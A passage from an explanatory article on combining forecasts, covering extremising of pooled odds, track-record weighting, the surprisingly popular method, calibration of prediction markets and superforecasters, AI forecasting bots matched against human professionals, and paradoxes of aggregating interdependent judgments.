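But the geometric mean of odds, unlike the arithmetic mean of probabilities, can have a worse Brier score than the members' average score. Suppose two people forecast 50% and 99.9% for an event that doesn't happen. Their Brier scores average 0.62. The arithmetic mean of their forecasts scores 0.56, while the geometric mean of their odds, equivalent to 97%, scores 0.94.

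### How far to extremise

The usual formula multiplies the average of the forecasters' log odds by a number a:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × average of ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is each person's probability and p is the pooled one. The formula is equivalent to raising the geometric mean of the odds to the power a, so setting a to 1 gives the plain geometric mean. For two forecasters who start from 50%, the right exponent is 1 if they have the same evidence, 1.5 in the example with one shared clue, and 2 if their evidence is independent.

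In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Jonathan Baron and four colleagues found that averaged probabilities were more accurate when moved closer to 0% or 100%, and gave two explanations. First, forecasters keep their estimates closer to 50% because they know they have only some of the evidence. Second, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. If the evidence justifies 95%, for example, a forecaster can be at most 5 points too high but much further too low. Using the median avoids the second effect but not the first.

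Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a one-parameter formula of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. It outperformed several widely used rules, even though the forecasts weren't distributed as the underlying model assumed. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that those rules included the mean and the median. The data were consistent with a best exponent anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.9, so they support extremising much more strongly than they support any particular amount of it.

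Satopää (2014) also concludes from results like these that forecasters are better understood as interpreting different information than as giving noisy readings of a single true probability. If forecasts were noisy readings, the best estimate would lie within their range, but moving outside that range often improves accuracy.

Extremising away from 50% can produce a badly wrong forecast if the forecasters didn't start from 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% is bolder there than one of 30%, although it is closer to 50%. Suppose two forecasters each start from 10%, find independent evidence of rain and say 30%. Each one's evidence has multiplied the odds by almost 4, so their combined forecast should be 62%. The formula above, with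 an exponent of 2, gives 16%.

The repair is to measure everything from the base rate, b:

log odds of p = log odds of b + a × (average log odds − log odds of b)

Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that shared evidence weakens the case for extremising, and that the best forecast can even be less extreme than the average. Their formulas, which start from the base rate, predicted loan defaults and defective used cars more accurately than existing methods, though the "experts" in those tests were statistical and machine-learning algorithms.

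Jaime Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, from late 2021, compared combining rules on 899 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better.

| Rule | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
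| The same, extremised away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| The same, extremised away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

The 36% is the share of these questions that ended in "yes". Nobody could have known it exactly in advance, so the last row somewhat overstates how well its method would have worked in practice, though Sevilla found signs that the share was fairly stable over time.

Choosing the exponent was less of a problem. Sevilla found in hindsight that an exponent of about 1.5 fit best, but one that the computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had derived from theory did just as well. They assumed that each extra forecaster adds less information than the last, and their exponent approaches 1.73 for large groups.

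Larger exponents can make the combined forecast less accurate. On about 850 of the site's questions, an exponent of 2.5 with equal weights scored 0.131, slightly worse than the 0.130 without extremising. Forecasters who can see the crowd's current forecast may already have allowed for each other's evidence, in which case extremising counts it twice. Extremising too much does as much harm as extremising too little by the same amount. The expected Brier score rises by 0.02 if the forecast is 84% when the right probability is 70%, or the reverse.

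Neyman suspects that people should extremise less when forecasts are close together, since agreement suggests that forecasters know the same things. This seems a sensible rule of thumb over many questions, but it can't determine how much to extremise on a single one. When the two forecasters both said 70%, the right answer could still have been 70% or 84%.

### Weighting by track record

Forecasters with better records should get more weight if none of them is biased and their errors are independent. The best weights are then proportional to 1/σ², where σ is a forecaster's typical error, so someone whose typical error is twice as large as another's should get a quarter of the weight.

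But nobody knows σ, and a short record gives a poor estimate of it. The table shows the typical error of a weighted average of two forecasts. In the last column, the weights come from each forecaster's errors on five earlier questions, assuming errors follow a bell curve.

| Typical errors of the two forecasters | Equal weights | Ideal weights | Weights from five past questions |
|---|---|---|---|
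| 10 and 12 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 and 20 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 9.7 |

When two forecasters are almost equally good, even ideal weights hardly improve the combined forecast, and weights estimated from their past records make it worse because they mostly reflect luck. Weighting by record would be worthwhile only after each had answered roughly 30 questions. When one forecaster is twice as good as the other, five questions are enough.

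Estimating the ideal weights takes more data for larger groups, especially if members' errors are correlated. The weights depend on the correlation between every pair of members, and a group of 20 has 190 pairs. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes rules that anyone can apply immediately, such as simple averaging, from those that need data on past performance, such as weighted averaging.

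*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* likewise notes that complex models in general need large amounts of training data, which human experts seldom provide, and that the prevailing view is that simple averages usually do better. Winkler and Poses, quoted by Lichtendahl and colleagues, wrote in 1993 that simple averages "seem to work as well as or better than fancier combining methods". Select crowds are a compromise, because they use records only to choose members and then weight those members equally.

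Forecasts can also be weighted by how recent they are, which doesn't require knowing the forecasters' track records or anything else about them. In Sevilla's table, giving recent forecasts more weight improved the mean's score from 0.138 to 0.122. Switching to odds and extremising away from 50%, with equal weights, improved the score by less. Recency weighting works because someone who answered last week has usually seen more news than someone who answered last year.

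### The surprisingly popular method

All of these rules start from what people believe. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, also use what people expect others to say. They ask two questions:

1. Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?
2. What percentage of people will answer "yes"?

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is actually Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect almost everyone to agree. Those who say no probably know about Harrisburg, but they realise that most people don't, so they also predict a majority for yes. The average prediction for yes is therefore higher than its actual share of the vote. "No" gets more votes than predicted, so the method selects it as the surprisingly popular answer.

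Prelec and colleagues compare this with a question that most people get right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Their simplified model of the two questions gives these figures:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
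| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different right answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. A rule can distinguish the questions by using the predictions, which differ between them.

The method can be explained with two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it isn't. More people would vote yes in the first world, and the method assumes that voters know roughly how many would do so in each. Since they aren't sure which world they live in, they predict a yes vote between the two figures. The actual yes vote is therefore higher than predicted if Philadelphia is the capital and lower if it isn't. For this to work, people must vote and predict honestly and reason well about the evidence, and there must be enough voters that chance doesn't decide the result.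 The evidence must also favour the right answer, because Prelec and colleagues prove only that their ideal voters will select the best answer given the evidence they have.

They tested the method on 490 items: state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged to be benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On 290 items where confidence was measured, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference could have been due to chance.

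The method reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted that answers would split almost evenly, so the method had little chance to overturn the majority. If everyone predicts exactly 50%, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's.

The artworks show why a majority can do worse than its members. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and allowed for it, so the vote counted that knowledge once per person. Extremising away from a base rate is meant to correct the same double counting. The surprisingly popular method reduced the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

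Unlike a prediction market, the method can handle questions that nobody will ever settle, such as what would have happened under a different policy. But people can manipulate it by predicting few votes for an answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring system that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

Surprisingly popular voting also becomes unwieldy when people have to rank several options. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million, too many for anyone to predict how common each ranking will be. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) proposes asking people to predict only one option or one ranking.

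Forecasting is a harder test than questions about state capitals, because nobody yet knows the answer. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, tried the method on 256 American football games. They later published a corrigendum for a coding error that had distorted the results for participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, the group in which hidden expertise would matter most.

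The method can also mistake an unusual belief for an informed one. Suppose people expect 97% of the public to say that astronauts have landed on the Moon, and only 92% do. The method then picks "no", because 8% gave that answer when only 3% were expected to. It uses only votes and predictions, so it can't distinguish these people, who are wrong, from those who correctly said no about Philadelphia.

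## Calibration: the record of forecasting crowds

A forecaster can get a poor Brier score in several ways. Her 70% chances might come true only half the time, she might say 50% about everything, or she might be good at forecasting but have drawn hard questions. Sorting the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability separates these cases, because the score then splits into three parts:

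Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here f is the probability stated in a group, o is the share of that group's events that happened, and ō is the share that happened across all questions. Larger groups count for more in the averages. The first part is the calibration error. The second is resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Higher resolution lowers the score. The third is base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the questions and is largest, at 0.25, when half of the events happen.

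In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) uses sport to show why the split matters. In a league without draws, every game has one winner and one loser, so a forecaster who gives every team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone predict who will win. The table compares her with two other forecasters over 200 games, of which the home team wins half.

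| Forecasts of a home win | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20%, and the favoured team wins 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 100% or 0%, and wrong once in 100 games | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The first forecaster is the only one with no calibration error, but she has by far the worst score. The second is too cautious, but anyone who knows his record can treat his 80% as 90%, which lowers his score to 0.09. Extremising corrects a crowd's forecast in the same way. This kind of adjustment can't help the first forecaster, because she gives the same forecast whichever team is going to win.

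### A million settled questions

In October 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and three other researchers from Tel Aviv University published a study in *PNAS* of calibration on four forecasting platforms. People bet real money on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. They bet play money on Manifold, and on Metaculus they state probabilities without betting. The study analysed 1,014,122 forecasts in 12 domains over a decade, according to the Hebrew article *Study from Tel Aviv University* (Blizovsky, 2026).

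According to the abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), the forecasts were well calibrated overall, across the platforms and in many of the domains, with exceptions in "highly consequential areas". Blizovsky reports that the crowds overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. The tournament forecasters who missed the AI milestones had instead underestimated the chances of events in technology, so a correction that suits one crowd may not suit another.

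A forecasting platform can be well calibrated overall and still make large errors in particular domains. Suppose it gives a 30% chance to each of 1,000 events involving wars and 1,000 involving elections. If 20% of the war events and 40% of the election events happen, then 30% happen overall, and the platform looks perfectly calibrated. But someone interested in a particular war would get a more accurate estimate by lowering the platform's forecast to about 20%.

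An earlier version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, reported that crowds are well calibrated early on, when information is scarce, and inferred that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract says only that the forecasts contain meaningful information. This caution is justified, because a forecaster who gave every question the same base-rate probability would also be calibrated from the first day.

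### What a price of 70 cents has meant

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked inside the overall picture, using 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each kind of contract he fitted a line relating prices to outcomes:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds implied by the price

The number a measures overall bias, such as prices that are generally too high. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply and outsiders win less often. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices can be read as probabilities.

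Ignoring any general lean, Le's values of b for Kalshi imply that contracts priced at 70 cents paid out about this often:

| Subject | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours before | 2 to 7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 70% | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Weather | 64% | 68% | 73% | 76% |

Prices set more than a month ahead were too close to 50 cents in nearly every subject. Political prices were too close to 50 cents at almost every horizon, and this also held on Polymarket. Weather prices in the last day or so were too far from 50 cents. A separate check that doesn't assume a straight-line relationship gave similar results. In that check, a price of 75 cents corresponded to a chance of about 89% in politics and 69% in weather.

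The size of the trade mattered too. On Kalshi's political markets, prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the right probability than prices in trades of a single contract. By the same calculation, a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 81% in the large trades and 73% in the small ones. This is hard to explain, since one would expect people who stake more to know more, and Le doesn't claim to know the reason. On Polymarket, the difference was within the margin of error.

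These millions of trades provide much less evidence than millions of independent forecasts would, because all the trades in one contract share one outcome, and contracts on the same election tend to be wrong together. Le's political data from Kalshi cover only 850 events, and when he allowed for this, the estimated effect of trade size could have been anywhere from slight to very large. He also concludes that about half of the variation in b across subjects, horizons and trade sizes is noise. Political prices are still too close to 50% after these checks, but the exact percentages in the table are uncertain.

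Political markets had the worst calibration on Kalshi and also the best Brier score:

| Subject | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.119 |
| Finance | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.156 |
| Weather | 0.000 | 0.057 | 0.172 |
| Sports | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.185 |

Judging markets by calibration alone would favour sports over politics, even though political prices distinguished far better between events that happened and events that didn't. Political prices were too close to 50%, but a reader can correct for this by moving them towards 0% or 100%.

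### Why easy questions flatter a crowd

Decker calls calibration "kind of a dumb standard" and prefers the Brier score, but that can also mislead, because a platform can list questions whose answers are nearly certain and keep questions open after the answer has become obvious. Suppose a crowd gives 99% to 900 such questions, of which 891 turn out as expected, and 50% to 100 open ones, of which half happen. The crowd is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.034, far better than any in the table above, even though its forecasts on the open questions are no better than coin flips. Le left out trades at prices below 5 cents or above 95 cents, which removes the most obvious of these cases, but he still can't say whether political traders were well informed or just had easier questions.

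Comparing a crowd's forecast with a rival forecast of the same events, made at the same time, accounts for how easy the questions are. Decker made several such comparisons and found that prediction markets consistently did better than the alternatives, except for sports betting odds, which also come from a market.

### Tomorrow's temperature

Weather is a demanding test for a crowd because its forecasts are compared with those of a professional service that has satellites and supercomputers. Kalshi lists contracts on the next day's highest temperature in several American cities, each covering a narrow range. Suppose the contract for 82–83°F costs 30 cents, 84–85°F costs 50 cents and 86–87°F costs 20 cents. Averaging the midpoints of these ranges, weighted by price, gives a forecast of 84.3°F.

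*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compares market forecasts with six public forecasts over 7,590 city-days in seven cities. The best of the six was the National Blend of Models, a statistical mixture of weather models that the US National Weather Service updates every hour. Crosier also built a harder benchmark by combining all six, weighting each only by its performance in that city up to the day before.

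| | First hour of trading | Evening before | Morning of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the market | 2.44°F | 2.21°F | 1.88°F |
| Typical error of the National Blend | 2.70°F | 2.45°F | 2.12°F |
| Market's advantage over the National Blend | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Market's advantage over the six combined | 3% | 4% | 3% |

The last row is the fairer measure of what the traders added, because they can read all six forecasts for free and so should do at least as well as a sensible average of them. Most of the market's lead over the National Blend disappears when the market is compared with the combination instead, which suggests that the traders mainly combined public forecasts well. The remaining lead is less than a tenth of a degree, and by the final morning it could plausibly be due to chance. Crosier mentions that Patrick Brown, who studied another exchange's temperature markets,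 also found a much smaller lead over a combination than over any single forecast.

The market's lead over the National Blend was largest where forecasting is hard. The lead was 10% to 16% from November to June, when the Blend's errors are large, and 1% to 4% from July to October. The market had no reliable lead in Miami, where cold fronts rarely arrive and the Blend is already within about 1.6°F the day before.

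Crosier also argues that the public forecast slowly catches up with the market. After a typical disagreement, the National Blend's next update moved 0.063°F towards the market, about four times the 0.016°F that the market moved after a typical update of the Blend. Both movements were tiny, and by its last update the Blend had closed only about 15% of the gap.

The record for economic statistics is similar but smaller. Anthony Diercks, Jared Katz and Jonathan Wright compared Kalshi's prices with established forecasts of American inflation, unemployment and interest rates. The market was more accurate than the consensus of professional forecasters on headline inflation, and about equally accurate on unemployment and on inflation without food and energy. Traders can read the consensus before they bet, so one would expect them to at least match it. The government publishes these figures once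 a month, so a market that has existed for a few years can be tested against only a few dozen releases of each.

### The Good Judgment Project

Comparing platforms after the fact doesn't show whether a good record comes from the method or from the people it attracts. The Good Judgment Project, by contrast, could assign people to methods. It won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, in four seasons of about nine months each. Its volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests. They answered 85 to 147 questions a season, mostly about world politics, and could change their forecasts until each question closed.

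The project tested training and teamwork as well as ways of combining forecasts. Philip Tetlock, one of its leaders, and Dan Gardner report in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that a tutorial of about an hour made people roughly 10% more accurate for a season, and that teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. Team members could share information and criticise each other's reasoning, but each still made a separate forecast.

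At the end of each season, the top 2% of each group became superforecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this selection improved accuracy, and whether it worked in markets as well as in polls. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities and a formula combines them. The project's formula used only the more recent forecasts, gave much more weight to people with good records, and extremised the result (moved it closer to 0% or 100%). The markets used play money and a Hanson-style automated market maker.

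These are the crowds' Brier scores on the 136 questions of the last season. The project added up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the usual score, so always forecasting 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

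Crowds of superforecasters had scores about 21% better than crowds three times their size. The polls did slightly better than the markets, but the difference could have been chance. Choosing good forecasters mattered more than the formula for combining their forecasts, since a plain average of the superforecasters' probabilities beat a combination of the ordinary forecasters' probabilities that used every refinement. Even two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people in total, beat the full crowd of 430 ordinary forecasters.

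Only the ordinary forecasters were randomly assigned to markets or polls. Superforecasters mostly stayed with the method they knew or chose for themselves, so the comparison between their market and their poll is weaker. They also had other advantages over ordinary forecasters, including workshops and, in the polls, contact with each other. That contact can't fully explain their better results, because superforecasters in the market worked separately and most had come straight from the ordinary markets. They still beat the ordinary traders by about as much as superforecasters in the polls beat the ordinary poll forecasters.

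Splitting the scores shows where the superforecasters' advantage lay. (These Brier scores are higher than those above because they ignore near misses on questions with ordered answers.)

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poll | 0.008 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Superforecaster poll | 0.009 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary market | 0.011 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Superforecaster market | 0.021 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

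The ordinary poll had the best calibration of the four methods but the worst overall score, because the other three had better resolution.

The superforecasters' market had the largest calibration error, apparently because its prices were too close to 50%, as Le found with political prices. When Atanasov and colleagues moved its prices further from 50%, by an amount that had worked the season before, its score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, almost level with the poll's 0.156. This play-money market therefore erred in the same direction as the very different real-money market Le studied.

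An earlier paper from the project, published in 2017, found that team polls clearly beat markets, but the traders in that comparison dealt directly with each other rather than with an automated market maker. In the third season, the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one type of market or the other. Markets with the automated market maker scored better, at 0.211 compared with 0.245, which removed most of the polls' lead. The difference was largest soon after a question opened and on questions that few people traded, when a trader may find nobody to deal with.

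Polls seem better than markets at identifying skilled forecasters. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between one season's ranking and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large lucky bet can give a trader a high ranking for the season. Even so, traders who reached the top 2% did as well as the best poll forecasters once both groups were working together in superforecaster teams.

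### Real money and play money

The project's markets had leaderboards and gift certificates for taking part, but nobody could lose money. People have long disagreed about whether that matters. In 2003 the Pentagon planned a prediction market on geopolitical events, but dropped it after an outcry in Congress. According to *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), some of the plan's defenders, including the economist Justin Wolfers, argued that such a market needed real money to work. Emile Servan-Schreiber, an entrepreneur who has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years, says his own experiment proved them wrong.

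In 2004, Wolfers and his co-authors published a comparison of forecasts for 208 American football games on two websites, one using real money and one using play money. They found the two about equally accurate. However, people betting play money could look up the bookmakers' odds, which real money had helped to set. This was less of a problem for the Good Judgment Project, since most of its questions had no betting market to copy. But the project never ran a real-money market alongside its play-money one, so its results show that play money can produce good forecasts, but not whether real money would have produced better ones.

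Comparing large markets with small ones reveals little about whether more money makes prices more accurate, because people bet more on questions that interest them, and those may be harder or easier to predict than the rest. Decker used Polymarket's public records to avoid this problem. Suppose two people take opposite sides of an evenly priced election contract, and one also bets on the weather in New York while the other bets on a basketball team. The election winner is mostly lucky, but he tends to bet his winnings in the markets he already likes. If the weather bettor wins, the New York weather markets get extra money for a reason unrelated to how predictable the weather is.

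Decker found that this extra money didn't move prices, so it didn't affect accuracy in the short run. The likely reason is that other traders were already keeping prices in line with the evidence. He adds that the prospect of larger winnings may still lead people to build better forecasting methods, an effect that a sudden windfall can't reveal. This is probably the best argument for using real money, because people will forecast carefully for points and a place on a leaderboard, but a firm that spends a million dollars on a weather model will want a financial return.

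### Machines as competitors

Forecasting programs built on language models now compete with the best human crowds. Metaculus regularly matches ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, against the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals don't answer. Each side's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its ten members' probabilities.

The match score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two sides gave to what actually happened. A lead of 20 points on a question means, for example, that one side gave the outcome 61% and the other gave it 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question in each season:

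| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is about as small as the difference between forecasting 50% and forecasting 50.1%. It is a statistical tie, because if the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. Scores vary so much from question to question that a real lead of a few points could go unnoticed, but a lead as large as the one in 2025 would have shown up.

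The professionals still did better as individuals. In the summer, four of the ten beat every bot, and the professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Since the two teams tied, the bots may have gained more from being combined, though some of the individual rankings will be due to luck. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the team of the best ten, as one would expect if the weaker bots make similar mistakes.

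Bots have also started winning open contests. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that luck plays a large part in one of these, the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions. In the spring of 2026, people came first and second and an AI third. On 20 August, during the summer contest, bots were first, fourth and fifth on the leaderboard shown in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, and AFP reported that no AI had won before. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of these bots, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. With so few questions and so many entrants, the winner of one Cup needn't be the best forecaster in it, so the results are better evidence that several bots are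 near the top than that any one of them is the best.

Results from ForecastBench, a running test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts for the test in 2024, on different questions, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the new ones.

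Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that step. The company, which grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' forecasts, says that in its work for clients it hasn't found language models that match its own forecasters, though it admits that the sample is small. It also says that Metaculus's professionals had led the bots in every match "by a large margin". That was a fair description of the matches up to mid-2025, but not of either match held in 2026.

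Good Judgment also objects that an AI that relies on market prices will move whenever the market moves, including when traders overreact to the news. Such a bot would add little to a crowd, because it would repeat the market's errors. At least one system seems to have done more than follow the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a program that searched the news and combined several forecasts of its own for each question. On questions from busy prediction markets, the program's forecasts were less accurate than the market price, but an average of the two was more accurate than the price alone.

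## From shared estimates to collective decisions

Galton wanted councils to set grants by taking the median of their members' proposals. But the usual case for averaging assumes a single question with a true answer, and people who have no reason to lie about it. A council's decision about whether to build a flood barrier can break all of these assumptions. The council needs several estimates that fit together, such as the chance of a flood and the damage one would do. Councillors who own houses by the river may have a reason to exaggerate both. Even if everyone agrees on the figures, the council still has to choose between protecting forty houses and repairing a school, and no measurement can settle that choice.

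### Answers that contradict each other

Dietrich and List imagine three economists forecasting a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, which is the product of the first two.

| | Output per worker | Workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist 1 | €116,000 | 25 million | €2,900 billion |
| Economist 2 | €87,000 | 39 million | €3,393 billion |
| Economist 3 | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,756 billion |
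| Median | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,900 billion |
| Mean | €103,000 | 30 million | €3,016 billion |

Each economist's GDP figure equals their output per worker multiplied by their number of workers, but this doesn't hold for the group's medians or means. Multiplying the median output per worker by the median number of workers gives €2,756 billion, while the median GDP forecast is €2,900 billion. Multiplying the means, €103,000 and 30 million, gives €3,090 billion, which also differs from the mean GDP forecast.

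Majority votes can contradict each other in the same way. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts vote on whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain level by 2050, whether passing it would make the Arctic Ocean ice-free, and whether the ocean will be ice-free.

| | Gases will pass the level | If they do, the ice will go | The ice will go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
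| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three experts accept each step of the argument, but two of the three reject its conclusion, even though none of them contradicts himself.

Dietrich and List prove that a cleverer rule can't fix this without giving something up. If three or more questions depend on each other as these do, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

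- It works for any answers, as long as each member's own answers are consistent.
- The group's answers are always consistent.
- Every member counts equally.
- It doesn't favour one view over another. If certain members can carry a view against the rest, they could also carry the opposing view if the two sides swapped.
- It settles each question using only the members' answers to that question.
- The group's answer stays the same if another member comes round to it.

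The usual remedy is to drop the fifth condition. The panel takes medians or votes only on the premises, then derives the other answers from them. The economists would report output per worker of €106,000 and 26 million workers, and therefore a GDP of €2,756 billion, even though two of them expect a higher GDP. The result depends on which questions count as premises. If the panel had started from GDP and the number of workers, it would have put output per worker at about €111,500. In a system as complex as an economy or a climate, it may not be obvious which questions to treat as premises.

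Voting on premises can also be more accurate than voting on the verdict. Suppose a defendant is liable only if he signed a contract and broke it, and he did both. Each of 101 jurors independently has a 70% chance of being right about each point. A juror then finds him liable only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so a majority vote on the verdict is right only 42% of the time. Separate votes on the two points would almost certainly both be right, and so lead to the right verdict. A small jury can do better by voting on the verdict. If he signed the contract but didn't break it, three such jurors are right 89% of the time when they vote on the verdict and 83% when they vote on the points. This is partly because a juror who is wrong about both points still reaches the right verdict.

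The medians don't contradict each other if the same economist is in the middle on every question, because they are then all her forecasts, which are consistent. This would happen if the economists fell in the same order from pessimist to optimist each time. Here they don't, because Economist 2 expects the lowest output per worker but the most workers. Contradictions are also unlikely in a very large crowd whose medians are close to the truth, because the true figures can't contradict each other.

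### Members who want a particular answer

In the earlier example, the committee's three members expect a project to cost £10, £20 and £60 million. The third member can raise the mean by exaggerating, but not the median, because her estimate is already above it. She could move the median only by claiming to expect less than £20 million, which would take it further from her own estimate. Similarly, the member who expects £10 million could only raise the median, which would also take it further from that member's estimate.

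This protection depends on people wanting the group's answer to match what they believe. If the member who expects a cost of £10 million is a contractor who wants a generous budget, he can say £60 million instead and raise the median from £20 million to £60 million. Two of the three members acting together can set the median at any value.

The protection can also fail when questions depend on each other. Suppose the economists' panel estimates GDP by multiplying its median estimate of output per worker by its median estimate of the number of workers. Economist 1 believes GDP will be €2,900 billion, but the panel is about to report €2,756 billion. He expects 25 million workers, but if he claims to expect 27.36 million, that becomes the median and raises the panel's GDP figure to €2,900 billion. This makes the panel's estimate of the number of workers worse in his view, but he will do it if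 he cares mainly about GDP.

Dietrich and List show that when questions depend on each other in this way, any rule that meets the first four conditions above will sometimes reward a member for lying. They add that members may not take the opportunity. Economist 1 had to know his colleagues' figures to calculate his lie, so collecting answers in secret makes such lies harder. But a committee member who lies usually risks nothing, whereas someone who manipulates a prediction market can expect to lose money to better-informed traders.

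### Whether voters are looking for the truth

Surowiecki sees no agreed standard of right and wrong in politics. He thinks democracy mainly deals with cooperation and coordination, or how people with different aims can live together to their mutual benefit. But Sunstein notes that Surowiecki also distrusts rule by a technocratic elite, because he thinks insulated officials lack the information to decide well. That objection is about knowledge, so he still gives facts some role in politics.

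In her 2013 book *Democratic Reason*, Landemore bases her case for democracy on knowledge, arguing that rule by the many tends to produce better decisions than rule by a few. Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), to which she responds, and the philosopher Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) are more pessimistic about voters. Landemore's argument depends on several premises.

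Applying the wisdom of crowds to democracy assumes that some political decisions are better than others, whatever people vote for. Surowiecki doubts this, but Caplan and Brennan accept it, since they think voters often choose badly. The assumption is most plausible for the factual parts of a decision, such as a council's estimate of the chance of a flood, which can be wrong. But if 60 people would rather build a flood barrier and 40 would rather repair a school, the 40 haven't made an error for the majority to cancel out. A vote may still be the fairest way to choose between the two projects.

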